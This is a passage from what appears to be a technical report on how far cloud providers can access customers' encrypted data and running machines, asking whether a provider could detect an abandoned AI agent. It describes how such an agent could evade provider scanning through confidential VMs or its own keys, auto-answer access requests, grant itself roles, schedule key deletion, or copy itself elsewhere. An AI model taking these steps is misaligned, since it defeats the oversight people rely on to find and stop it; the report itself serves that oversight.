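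Rogers considers external keys the most robust protection because the provider never receives the key. That is true of the master key, but AWS still needs the data key in readable form to encrypt or decrypt anything. *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM* (2026), which describes a working version with the master key on a home computer, concludes more cautiously that switching off the computer would prevent future decryption, but AWS could already have copied the readable data or kept the data keys. It advises anyone who regards the provider itself as the threat to encrypt data before uploading it or to stay out of the cloud.

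Encrypting data before uploading it keeps the key away from AWS's storage services. But if a rented machine has to use the data, it needs the key in its memory, where the customer again relies on the Nitro design to protect it.

An external key would suit an ownerless AI workload poorly, because someone has to maintain the equipment that holds the key. If an abandoned agent depended on a key server in a dissolved company's office and that server was switched off, the agent could keep using the disk already attached to its machine, but it could not reattach the disk once detached.

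### What disabling a key does

Disabling a master key stops new decryption but does not interrupt a running machine, because the Nitro Card already has the data key and an attached disk keeps working. Once the customer detaches the disk, the card discards the data key, and the next attempt to attach the disk fails. Disabling the key can also take several minutes to take effect throughout KMS, according to AWS.

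Disabling a key is a poor way to stop an agent, and it doesn't help anyone read the agent's files. Suppose the shell company's director disables the key and then stops the machine. The agent can no longer start from that disk, but AWS still has only encrypted blocks. AWS runs KMS, so it could presumably produce the same result by refusing the account's requests.

A customer can re-enable a disabled key, but deleting a key is permanent. AWS makes customers schedule deletion in advance and lets them cancel while it is pending. An agent with permission to manage its own key could schedule the key's deletion. If nobody cancelled in time, any encrypted copies AWS had preserved as evidence would be unreadable, even to an owner who later came forward to help.

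### Following 140 GB of model weights

Suppose the shell company runs an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 GB. The company stores the file in S3, copies it to a network disk and loads it onto GPUs, and the weights are protected differently in each place.

S3's software handles the readable weights at least twice, once when it encrypts the uploaded file for storage and again when it decrypts the file for the machine to download. Encrypted connections protect the file only while it travels to and from S3. AWS's page on operator access lists KMS, EC2 and several other services as having no technical means of staff access, but does not mention S3. The list isn't presented as complete, so S3 may have similar protection, but it is safer to assume that it relies on restricted permissions, logs and Forward Access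 Sessions. If the shell company encrypted the file before uploading it, S3 would hold only unreadable data. Staff might still see the file's name, since AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* excludes resource identifiers from its definition of customer content.

The machine then writes the weights to its EBS volume. If the volume is encrypted, the EBS servers and any snapshots (saved copies of the disk) contain only encrypted data. AWS as a company would have to get the data key from KMS or the card to read it. If the shell company left encryption off, EBS's software could read all 140 GB.

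To run the model, the machine loads the weights into main memory, where disk encryption no longer protects them. The customer's software and the agent can both read them there. AWS staff have no command for reading them, although on most Nitro hosts the hypervisor could still access the weights.

Finally, the weights move into GPU memory. Two GPUs with 80 GB each would hold them and leave 20 GB for the model's working data. To use a single GPU, the shell company would need a larger recent chip or a compressed version of the model. The customer's software controls the GPUs and can copy the weights back out. AWS's claim of no operator access extends to GPUs, and the requirements Wilson listed for running AI models include keeping weights and inputs from operators.

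An investigator would gain little from reading these copies of the weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The agent's instructions, logs and saved passwords would be far more useful, but on an encrypted disk the same data key would protect them and the weights. Anything the agent kept only in main or GPU memory would be lost when AWS stopped the machine.

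## How do confidential virtual machines exclude the provider's own software?

On most Nitro hosts, customers still depend on AWS's hypervisor to keep their data secret. Confidential virtual machines remove that dependence because the processor blocks the hypervisor from reading or changing their memory. The two main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

### Keeping the hypervisor out of memory

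Each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary encryption key, which the hypervisor never receives. An engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). If an operator ran Rocha and Correia's dump-core command on an AMD host, the file would hold only encrypted data, and on an Intel TDX host the operator could not get even the encrypted data.

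Encryption alone doesn't stop tampering. Under AMD's earlier design, plain SEV, a hypervisor could save an encrypted page (a 4-kilobyte block of memory) and put it back later, restoring an old list of authorised users. SEV-SNP prevents this with a reverse map table, which records whether each page that virtual machines can use belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or AMD's secure processor (a small separate processor that manages keys). Only the owner can write to the page, according to enclaive's *Reverse Map Table*.

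The table also ties each physical memory location to a single address inside the customer's machine, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*. The customer's operating system accepts each page before using it. If the hypervisor later swaps the page for another, the acceptance lapses and the processor raises an error.

TDX does a similar job in software. Intel writes and signs the TDX module, a small program that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The module records the owner of each page and controls the translation tables for private memory, so the hypervisor has to call the module to add or remove a page. The Nitro Isolation Engine has much the same role on Graviton5, but AWS writes and signs it.

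The processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, need protection too. The hypervisor takes over from a running machine many times a second, and each time the registers may contain part of a password. Before it takes over, an AMD processor encrypts the registers' contents, while on Intel processors the TDX module saves them in protected memory and clears the registers. The hypervisor still needs some values, for example to emulate a device, so the customer's operating system copies only those into a page that both can read.

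The hypervisor also loads the first software into a new machine, and it could load a doctored version. As it loads each page of memory, AMD's secure processor or the TDX module adds that page to a fingerprint called the launch measurement. Doctored software produces a different measurement, which attestation will reveal.

AMD (2020) cautioned in its white paper on SEV-SNP that readers should treat each description as a goal and not a guarantee.

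### What the host still controls

The hypervisor still decides when a confidential virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, as Brijesh Singh of AMD noted in a 2021 talk. It can also pause the machine or shut it down. Nvidia's white paper on confidential GPUs, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, gives cutting off the network or power as examples of what a hostile host could do. The encryption keys disappear when the machine closes or the GPU resets. A provider could therefore stop the shell company's agent at once, but would lose any chance of decrypting what the agent had in memory.

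Network cards and disks normally cannot reach private memory, so the machine has to pass outgoing data through shared pages. The host can read anything the customer leaves unencrypted there, and it can see the size and timing of every transfer. With TDX, users must set up disk encryption themselves inside the machine, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

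Some side channels, which leak information indirectly, also remain. Singh listed page faults as one example. A hypervisor can make memory pages temporarily unavailable and see which ones the virtual machine tries to use.

Administrators can sometimes get into a confidential virtual machine through the customer's own management tools. Many companies use Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use the command kubectl exec to open a command line inside the confidential machine and work there as root. If the customer buys Kubernetes as a managed service, that administrator may work for the provider. The researchers' system, EnclaveX, disables memory dumps inside the machine and gives keys only to an application that has passed a separate attestation.

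### How attestation releases a secret

Attestation lets a customer withhold a secret until a machine has proved what it is running. Suppose the shell company rents a TDX machine with an Nvidia GPU. It leaves the key to its encrypted disk with a key broker, a program on a computer it trusts. The process then works roughly as follows, based on the account by Schambach and colleagues:

1. **Measurement.** The TDX module fingerprints the machine's first software as it loads. That software then fingerprints the operating system before starting it.
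2. **Challenge.** The broker sends a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The machine creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and includes the public one, along with the random number, in its request for a report.
3. **Signature.** The TDX module produces the report. A protected Intel program on the host, the quoting enclave, signs it with a key that Intel has certified.
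4. **GPU report.** The GPU answers a challenge of its own. It signs a report about its firmware and settings, using a key certified by another key that Nvidia built into the chip.
5. **Verification.** The broker checks both signatures back to Intel and Nvidia, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the GPU's certificates. It compares the machine's measurements with values the customer has approved, and the GPU's with a list that Nvidia publishes.
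6. **Release.** If everything matches, the broker encrypts the disk key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only that machine can open it.

On an AMD host, the secure processor signs the machine's report directly. 

The checks took an average of 1.16 seconds when Schambach and colleagues ran them 100 times on a TDX machine with an H200 GPU. They would take somewhat longer in real deployments, because the researchers ran the verifier on the same host to avoid network delays. The researchers also skipped the check of Intel's signature, since their processors were pre-production models, and ignored GPU measurements that their software didn't recognise.

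A successful attestation shows which software started on which kind of hardware, but not whether the software is harmless or whether anyone is responsible for it. An abandoned agent could therefore pass every attestation check.

An attestation report doesn't always show where the machine will be running an hour later. Rocha and Correia's last attack took advantage of this. SEV-SNP makes the attack harder, because an ordinary host would not have the machine's key. Still, *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proposed design changes that would let third parties detect a machine's move to a vulnerable platform. Some products avoid the problem by not moving machines. Among its confidential machines, Google supports live migration (moving a running machine between hosts) only for those that use plain SEV.

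### Who signs, and whom the customer trusts

AWS has its own forms of attestation, including one for Nitro Enclaves, which let a customer isolate part of a rented machine for sensitive work. According to AWS, an enclave shares no memory or processor cores with the machine it came from and has no ordinary network connection or permanent storage. By default, even the customer's root user cannot log in to it. Enclaves suit tasks such as handling cryptographic keys, but they have no GPU, so a large AI model would run poorly inside one.

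NitroTPM, AWS's virtual version of a trusted platform module, covers a whole machine. It records fingerprints of the machine's software during startup. The customer builds an Attestable AMI, a machine image with a known fingerprint that serves as the template for starting machines. NitroTPM can then produce a signed statement that a machine started from that image, and the customer can configure KMS to release a key only to such a machine. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing all interactive access from the image, which would keep out both the customer's staff and AWS's.

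| Protection | What the signed statement covers | Whose certificates support it | Provider software outside the machine that could expose its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | First software in the machine, and AMD firmware versions | AMD | None, if the protection works as designed |
| TDX | First software in the machine, and the TDX module | Intel | None, if the protection works as designed |
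| Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's software image | AWS | Nitro Hypervisor |
| NitroTPM with an Attestable AMI | The machine's image and startup software | AWS | Nitro Hypervisor, or the Isolation Engine on Graviton5 |

A protection's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary Nitro machine, this includes AWS's cards, security chip, hypervisor and signing process, and the main processor, which AWS also designs if it is a Graviton. For SEV-SNP, it includes AMD's processor, firmware and signing keys, plus all the software inside the customer's machine. The provider often supplies the first firmware that runs there, so some of the provider's code may still be inside the protected area.

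Confidential virtual machines therefore don't necessarily have a smaller trusted computing base. Chrapek and colleagues noted that TDX customers must trust an entire operating system, whereas SGX, an older Intel technology, can protect a single program with only a small supporting library. The main advantage of a confidential virtual machine is that the company running the host no longer vouches for its own software. AWS could sign a new Nitro Hypervisor that reads memory, but a provider using TDX cannot sign a new TDX module.

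### Does Nitro count as confidential computing?

AWS defines confidential computing as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing. It distinguishes two kinds of protection. The first, which AWS considers more important, is protection from the cloud operator. AWS argues that all Nitro machines provide this automatically, with no changes to the customer's software. The second separates more trusted parts of a workload from less trusted ones, including when several organisations work together without fully trusting each other. AWS offers Nitro Enclaves for this.

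The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has a narrower definition. Nertney and Mandakolathur quote it as requiring a "hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment", an isolated area whose contents other software cannot read or change. They say the Consortium aims to protect data even from a "super user" with direct access to memory.

AWS's best argument is that customers mainly want to keep the provider out, and Nitro removes the login and commands that staff would use to get in. Customers also get this protection without choosing a special kind of machine.

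The opposing argument is that customers using an ordinary Nitro machine must trust AWS's account of what the host is running. The machine provides no attestation unless they set up NitroTPM or an enclave, so it does not meet the Consortium's definition by itself. It comes closer with either feature, since the quoted definition doesn't specify who must sign the attestation. But an attestation signed by AWS is weak evidence for a customer who distrusts AWS.

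AWS's claim to protect customers from its system software is also weaker than its claim to protect them from its staff, because the hypervisor has privileged access on hosts without the Isolation Engine. AWS's definition fits Nitro well as a barrier to employees, but the Consortium's definition better describes what a customer needs if the provider itself is the threat.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

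Protecting only the main processor would leave an AI model's weights and prompts exposed on the GPU. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

When the machine starts, Nvidia's driver inside it sets up shared encryption keys with the GPU. The driver encrypts the data it sends and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory. Results return the same way. Both sides count the messages, so the host cannot replay an old one. Gu and colleagues explain that the data is readable inside the GPU because the chip could not calculate with it otherwise. A hardware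 firewall keeps the host out.

Gu and colleagues tested this firewall on an H100 by trying to read about 4.2 million control register locations from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones mattered.

They also found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. A host could use this data to follow the progress of commands, and possibly to repeat or reorder them. The duration of a memory transfer could also reveal its size, since large transfers took longer than small ones. The team reported these findings to Nvidia. A provider could learn something about GPU activity from this information, but it would not include an agent's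 instructions or conversations.

Nvidia also disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode. Developers use these counters to see how efficiently their code runs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone could also use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on while keeping the encryption. The server's remote-management controller can still report basic information about the card's health, but Nvidia blocks its routes to customer data. Timing and tracing tools stop working properly even for the customer, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

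### How many GPUs can one machine use?

Nvidia's limits on how many GPUs a confidential virtual machine can use have changed quickly. The first general release for Hopper GPUs allowed only one per virtual machine, according to Nvidia's release notes. By April 2025, Nvidia supported eight H100 or H200 GPUs together in a mode called Protected PCIe. This mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. In August 2025, confidential mode on the B200 still worked only with a single GPU, according to release notes from Nvidia (2025).

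That limit no longer applies. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its current confidential-container design list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a maximum of eight GPUs, with encrypted NVLink, for both the B200 and B300. A customer who wants several GPUs must take every GPU on the host.

In a 2026 conference paper, Gu and colleagues still report the older limit, that confidential mode did not support multiple GPUs. They were describing their own H100 test machine, and the limit no longer applies to Nvidia's products in general.

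Nvidia's next system, the much larger Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia's partners were due to start selling it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

### How much speed does it cost?

In published tests, confidential mode reduced speed by about 1% to 63%. The range is wide because the mode barely slows the GPU's calculations but considerably slows its communication with the rest of the computer.

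Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured this directly by running each test twice on the same server, with the same disks and GPUs, and changing only the confidential settings. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. A language model writes its answer in short steps, and in one test each step needed about 185 commands. The extra 12 microseconds per command should add 2.2 milliseconds to each step, and the measured delay was 2.28. Each step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the model lost a third of its speed.

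Software can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling commands. In a simplified test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one bundle.

Loading a model is also slower in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a single H100 switched repeatedly between three small models during 20-minute runs. It handled 45–70% more requests with confidential mode off, mainly because new models didn't have to pass through the encrypted connection.

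The table gives the reduction in work completed per second, except for training, where it gives the extra time per step.

| Test | Hardware and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 on one Intel processor, TDX compared with an ordinary virtual machine | 3–7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Language model on an H100 | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 switching between models | 31–41% |
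| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8-billion-parameter model, short prompts and answers | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 11–13%, or 24% with a lower-precision number format |
| Nvidia | B300 system, 397-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |

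Small models on fast GPUs lose the most performance because they finish each calculation so quickly that communication takes up much of the time. In the H200 test, the loss fell from 63% to 35% as the researchers increased the number of requests processed together from 1 to 64. Companies that sell confidential computing reported the smallest losses, which depend on software changes that many customers will not have made. Even with tuned software, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14% loss when the large model gave short answers.

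The shell company's 140 GB model would fit on one B200, which has about 183 GB of usable memory. Asad and Grunseid reported encrypted transfer rates of 3.5 and about 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. Moving the weights to the GPU would take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about 3. That delay would hardly affect an agent that loads its model once and runs for months, so it is unlikely to deter anyone who wants to hide such an agent.

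### What the three largest providers offer

Google rents confidential virtual machines with plain SEV, SEV-SNP or TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. The choice matters because plain SEV lacks the reverse map table. Google also offers confidential mode on two types of single-GPU machine, one with an H100 and the other with an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU. Customers cannot join several of these machines into a cluster. Confidential virtual machines do not work with TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

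Microsoft's cloud, Azure, offers both SEV-SNP and TDX. In 2024 it added a confidential machine with one H100. 

AWS relies mainly on Nitro, with enclaves and NitroTPM for customers who want attestation. Since 2023, it has also offered SEV-SNP on some machines with AMD processors. With SEV-SNP, AMD's hardware protects memory from the Nitro Hypervisor, and AMD's certificates support attestation.

The shell company could therefore rent a confidential machine with one GPU from Google or Microsoft and run a compressed version of its model on it. To use eight GPUs in confidential mode, it would need a provider that rents out whole servers configured for that mode.

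## What happens on clouds where the provider keeps some access?

If the shell company rented an ordinary machine from Google or Microsoft instead of a confidential one, the provider would still have some ways to access its data. Both providers limit this access mainly through rules about who may look, for what reason and with whose consent.

Google Cloud staff have no access to customer data by default, according to a company white paper (Google Cloud, 2020). An employee who needs access must be on the right access list, use a trusted computer and a physical security key, and enter a reason, such as a support ticket number, into a tool that checks it. Some tools also require a second employee's approval. Google listed four reasons for access: a customer's request for help, a fault, a legal demand, or a Google review of a security, fraud, abuse or compliance problem. A suspected ownerless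 AI workload would fall under the fourth, which Google described as very rare.

### Google's three controls

Access Transparency is an access log that Google now turns on for every organisation that uses its cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*. Each entry gives the time, the file or machine involved, the type of action and the reason for it, along with the employee's job family, employer and location. Since November 2025, entries have also shown what permission the employee held, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes*. A "data read" permission means that the employee could have read customer data, not that they did. Some entries record access by an AI support agent instead of an employee. These entries give the job title as "Support Agent" and show question marks in place of the country.

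If a customer has switched on Access Approval, Google staff must get the customer's consent before they can reach the customer's data, and the customer can withdraw it at any time. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that the request arrives by email or as a message to the customer's software.

With Key Access Justifications, Google's systems must attach a reason code to every request to use an encryption key that the customer has enrolled, and the customer can set a policy that refuses certain codes. This is the strongest of the three controls because the data stays encrypted after a refusal. It is stronger still if the key is held outside Google, since Google's own software enforces the policy for keys in Google's key service.

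It is also the least widely available. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, it is offered only through Assured Workloads, a product for customers with strict legal or regulatory needs, and only some versions let the customer refuse requests. It also applies only when stored data is decrypted. Once the data is in a machine's memory, nobody needs to request the key again to read it.

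### One support case

Suppose a hospital stores medical scans with Google, encrypts them with its own key and uses all three controls. One file will not open.

1. A hospital administrator opens a support case. Google's front-line support staff work with information such as the name of the storage folder, and cannot see the scan.
2. An engineer decides that someone has to open the file. Access Approval emails a request to the administrator, and the engineer waits.
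3. The administrator approves. If the hospital signs its approvals with its own key, the policy on that key must also accept the reason.
4. The engineer opens the file. Google's storage service asks to use the encryption key and attaches the code for customer-initiated support. The hospital's policy allows that code, so the file decrypts.
5. Access Transparency records the access. In Google's sample entry for a case like this, an engineer with a desk in the United States read one stored file while in Canada. The entry includes the case number and a link to the approval. If more engineers join in, their entries carry the same event ID.

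If nobody has asked for help but Google wants to look at the shell company's files because it suspects abuse, the reason code is GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW. This code covers checks on whether a customer is following Google's terms, complaints from other people, and other signs of abuse. The white paper's example is a machine that Google's automatic detectors had flagged for mining bitcoin. Google investigated, found malware and removed it.

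The log includes abuse reviews, so the shell company could see that Google had looked. With Access Approval, the company could approve only requests tied to support cases. With Key Access Justifications, it could refuse key requests that carry the review code, which would keep its stored files encrypted.

Google staff could try to get around such a policy by resetting the organisation's main administrator account and then reading the files as though they were the customer. The reason codes would reveal this, because requests from the customer's account carry a different code for seven days after a reset, according to Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*. A policy could refuse that code too, but this would lock the customer out of its own data for the week.

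During an urgent outage, Google's system may approve an access request automatically instead of waiting for the customer's consent, and it records that it did so. Google Cloud disables automatic approval for some customers with European or partner-run controls. Under the 2020 white paper, staff could also proceed without approval during a security incident, but the current overview mentions only outages. An agent attacking other customers might count as an emergency under either version, but one that paid its bills and caused no disruption probably would not.

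### What the log leaves out

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five situations in which staff or systems can reach a customer's content without a log entry. The same exceptions apply to Access Approval. Some would be much more useful than others to someone who wanted to investigate without warning the customer.

- A legal ban on notice: Google makes no entry if the law forbids it to tell the customer. This is the clearest route to a secret investigation, but Google cannot impose the ban itself. Legal demands that come without a ban do appear in the log, under their own code.
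- Access that the customer has granted: if the customer's own settings give Google staff permission, their actions go into the customer's ordinary audit log, provided that it is on. This is of little use for a covert investigation, because the customer must have let the staff in beforehand.
- Access that isn't aimed at customer data: Google's example is an employee who looks up the average size of records in a database shared by many customers. Such statistics might help an investigator notice unusual activity, but they would not reveal an agent's instructions.
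- Names: an investigator can read the name of a project, storage folder or machine without leaving an entry. A machine called "agent-runner-01" would be suggestive, but whoever set it up could have called it anything. Listing all of a customer's machines may still leave a trace, since Google gives this as an example of an action that the log can show.
- Automated systems: Google's standard software can process customer content without an entry, provided that several people have reviewed the code for security and privacy.

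Most legal demands would go to the customer first. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* states that when a government asks for customer data, Google's policy is to direct the government to the customer. For an abandoned agent, that customer would be a company that no longer exists.

The exception for automated systems is probably the most important for detecting AI workloads. If an investigator wrote a quick script to search the shell company's files, the search would still be logged, because the script would not have been reviewed. But a permanent detector that ran across many customers' machines would probably qualify. It could then read content without notifying the customer or getting their consent, although a key policy might still keep it out of encrypted storage.

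### Microsoft, Oracle and AWS

Microsoft's equivalent of Access Approval is Customer Lockbox. According to *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* (Miller, 2026), it is free with an Azure support plan, but a global administrator, the customer's most powerful user, has to turn it on. A Microsoft engineer who cannot solve a problem with ordinary tools requests temporary permission through an internal system. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the system emails the customer's approvers. If none responds within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

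Microsoft lists three situations in which the customer receives no request. An engineer may come across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, for example when recording network traffic. Microsoft may also be answering a legal demand or handling an emergency, which now includes urgent action "to investigate a security or abuse incident". The 2024 version of the page lacked those words and listed only restoring services and protecting data. The change gives Microsoft's investigators more explicit permission than Google's documents give theirs. The exception still applies only to emergencies outside normal procedures, so it may not cover a mere suspicion that nobody is behind an account.

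Oracle's Operator Access Control gives customers the most detailed record of what provider staff do, including every command and keystroke. The service removes Oracle staff's permanent remote logins from the systems it covers (Oracle, 2026). When the customer approves a request, each employee gets a temporary account with one of five levels of access, ranging from limited work on the management servers to full access to the system. The customer can end the session at any time. But the service covers only staff who log in to type commands, not automated tools. It is also available only for certain dedicated databases and for Oracle equipment installed in customers' own buildings, which are unlikely places for an ownerless AI workload.

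AWS support staff work through a role that AWS creates in every customer's account. The role lets them see resource names, labels, permissions and usage statistics, but AWS hides fields that could contain customer data. The customer's CloudTrail log records each use. AWS says every customer can disable its support roles, but according to the instructions for this role, only customers who have an Enterprise Support plan and use AWS Organizations, a tool for managing several accounts together, can delete it. They have to ask their account manager.

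A newer AWS feature, Support authorization, covers cases in which support staff need information that might contain customer data. The customer creates a permit and signs it with a key it controls. *Amazon Web Services Support authorization concepts* explains that the permit specifies which actions staff may take and on which resources, and can set a time limit. The permit stops working when the support case closes. A permit can allow staff to read data from a database that AWS runs for the customer. This is consistent with the claim that AWS staff cannot read a rented machine's memory, but it shows that the claim doesn't cover everything a customer might store with AWS.

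### When the account holder is the suspect

All of these controls protect the account holder from the provider. They work well for the hospital, whose administrator reads the requests and can tell whether they make sense, but an ownerless AI workload may have nobody to do this.

If an agent is still running after the firm that started it has closed, requests for consent might go to a mailbox that nobody checks. No reply counts as a refusal, so the abandoned account gets the same protection as one with a careful owner. Notice is more useful when an agent is running on a stolen account, because the real customer may see an entry about a machine they never rented and report it.

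The case is harder when an agent controls the account itself. Providers let customers handle requests with software, because a large company might receive many and want to answer routine ones quickly. An agent with the right permissions could use the same features.

| Control | If nobody answers | How software could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Google Access Approval | No access, except in some emergencies | It can receive the request as a message and answer it through an API |
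| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | The request expires after four days | The customer can name a software identity as an approver |
| AWS Support authorization | No access | It can create permits automatically when requests arrive |

AWS suggests automatic permits for low-risk actions. An agent's permissions would depend on how the account was set up. On Google, for example, reading the log requires a specific role, and a cautious owner would not give that role to an agent. But if the agent had opened the account, or had taken over an administrator's login, it could give itself any role it needed.

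The provider therefore learns little from a reply about whether a person is there. A privacy-conscious start-up, a gang of fraudsters and an agent could all refuse the same request, and an approval might come from a short program that approves everything. Asking also risks alerting an agent to the investigation, and the agent could then delete its files, schedule the deletion of its encryption key or try to copy itself to another provider.

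### Reading memory through the hypervisor

Google also has an automated system, VM Threat Detection, that reads the memory of customers' machines. It is part of Google's hypervisor and scans a machine from outside while the machine keeps running. Google Cloud says customers do not have to install anything. Google first built the system to find cryptocurrency-mining programs, which intruders often run at a customer's expense.

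From outside, a machine's memory is a long series of unlabeled numbers. To identify the running programs, the scanner needs information about how the operating system arranges its records in memory. Researchers call this problem the "semantic gap". Peacock (2022) reported in *Announcing Virtual Machine Threat Detection now generally available to Cloud customers* that the scanner could interpret Linux memory well enough to name the program responsible in the vast majority of cases. Software inside the machine cannot detect when a scan takes place.

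The scanner collects the names of running applications and how much processor time each one uses. It also collects hashes (fingerprints) of memory pages, readings from the processor's performance counters, and information about the instructions that have run. It then looks for known threats in two ways. It compares the hashes with those of known mining programs, which works well for exact copies but can miss modified versions. It also uses YARA rules, which describe patterns that a threat is likely to contain, such as particular numbers used in mining calculations.

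Patterns can also match harmless software. Peacock described how the scanner mistook a customer's antivirus program for a miner because the program routinely looked up the internet addresses of mining services.

The scanner can also find rootkits, which are programs that alter the operating system to hide themselves. It compares the operating system's core with its expected fingerprints, and looks for programs that are waiting to run but do not appear in the system's own list. An agent that used a rootkit to hide from monitoring tools inside the machine might therefore be visible from outside. Google scans memory as soon as a machine is created and then every 30 minutes. It also makes temporary copies of the machine's disks and checks them for malware at least once a day.

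When Google introduced the scanner in February 2022, customers had to turn it on. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* presented this as a way to preserve customers' trust, while Cimpanu's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* said it was to avoid false alarms. The scanner was still optional when it became generally available that August. Google now turns it on automatically for organisations with the Premium version of Security Command Center, its security product, although they can switch it off. The shell company could avoid the scanner by not buying the product.

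The scanner skips confidential virtual machines because their memory is encrypted. In his 2022 announcement, Peacock also promised that Google would never process memory from them. Renting a confidential machine would therefore protect the shell company from the scanner even if Google ran it on every other machine.

Google's three access controls would probably not restrict the scanner, because Access Transparency and Access Approval make an exception for automated systems, and Key Access Justifications doesn't apply to data already in memory. The main limits on the scanner are Google's own code reviews, the customer's settings and the encryption on confidential machines. The scanner shows that a large provider can routinely inspect running machines without the customer's software noticing, though this doesn't mean that a Google employee can browse a customer's memory. Google says that automated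 systems process the contents, and the customer receives a finding about the threat. AWS has chosen not to give its hypervisor an equivalent function.

### What a scan could show about an AI workload

Google's published list of threats includes miners, rootkits and other malware, but not AI agents. The same methods could probably detect agents too. Many people run open-weight models with the same few publicly available programs, known as model servers, and Google could fingerprint these in advance, as it does with miners. It could also write rules to look for text common in agent harnesses, such as the instructions that tell a model how to run commands.

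On the shell company's machine, such a scan might show that a model server was running, that it had been busy all week, and that an agent harness was sending it requests. The scan would be less reliable if the agent used unusual or modified software. If the harness ran on a separate machine with an Arm processor, the current scanner could not examine that machine. Google's description of the scanner also doesn't mention reading GPU memory, where most of the model would be.

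A bigger problem is that all of these findings would be normal. A mining program on a company's web server is suspicious because the company probably didn't put it there, but thousands of customers rent GPU machines to run AI models, and many want their agents to work for long periods without supervision. A detector that flagged every model server would mostly flag paying customers using the machines as intended.

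A closer look at memory would not settle who was responsible either, because memory holds only clues about that. A firm's agent might go for months without new instructions while an employee checked its results every morning on another computer. The provider cannot tell from a program's name and processor use whether that employee exists or would respond if contacted. The scan could help the provider decide which accounts to ask about, but the provider would still have to find the person responsible.

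### What customers can scan on AWS

Google also sells malware scanning for machines on AWS. It checks their disks for known malware but cannot scan their memory, because that requires Google's hypervisor. The customer needs the Enterprise version of Security Command Center and has to turn the feature on for its whole organisation.

A disk scan could find a copy of a known model server or harness, but it could not show whether the program was running. Encryption can also prevent the scan. Google Cloud's disk scanner, for example, does not support disks encrypted with keys that the customer manages or supplies, so the shell company could avoid it by using its own key.

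To monitor running programs on AWS, a customer can install a security agent (an ordinary monitoring program, not an AI system). It runs inside the machine, where it can see programs and files without help from the hypervisor. But the customer has to install it, and an intruder who gains full control of the machine may be able to disable it or feed it false information. Peacock gave this vulnerability to intruders as one reason for putting Google's scanner in the hypervisor.

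These tools can help a company find an intruder's AI agent on its own machines. They would be of little help in finding the shell company's agent, because nobody there would have a reason to install them, and the agent could remove them if it had full control of the machine.

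## Could a provider give itself access again?

AWS's statement that no mechanism exists for reading a customer's memory describes the Nitro System as it runs today. AWS writes and signs the system's software and owns the servers, so the company might be able to build one by changing the software or tampering with the hardware, even if no employee could do it alone. A government might also order the company to do so.

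### What NCC Group checked

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, in late 2022 to review its claims about Nitro. In *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the review, Redford and Kuan (2023) examined whether Nitro's design supported seven of those claims. They considered what an operator, a Nitro developer, or someone who assigns staff permissions could do.

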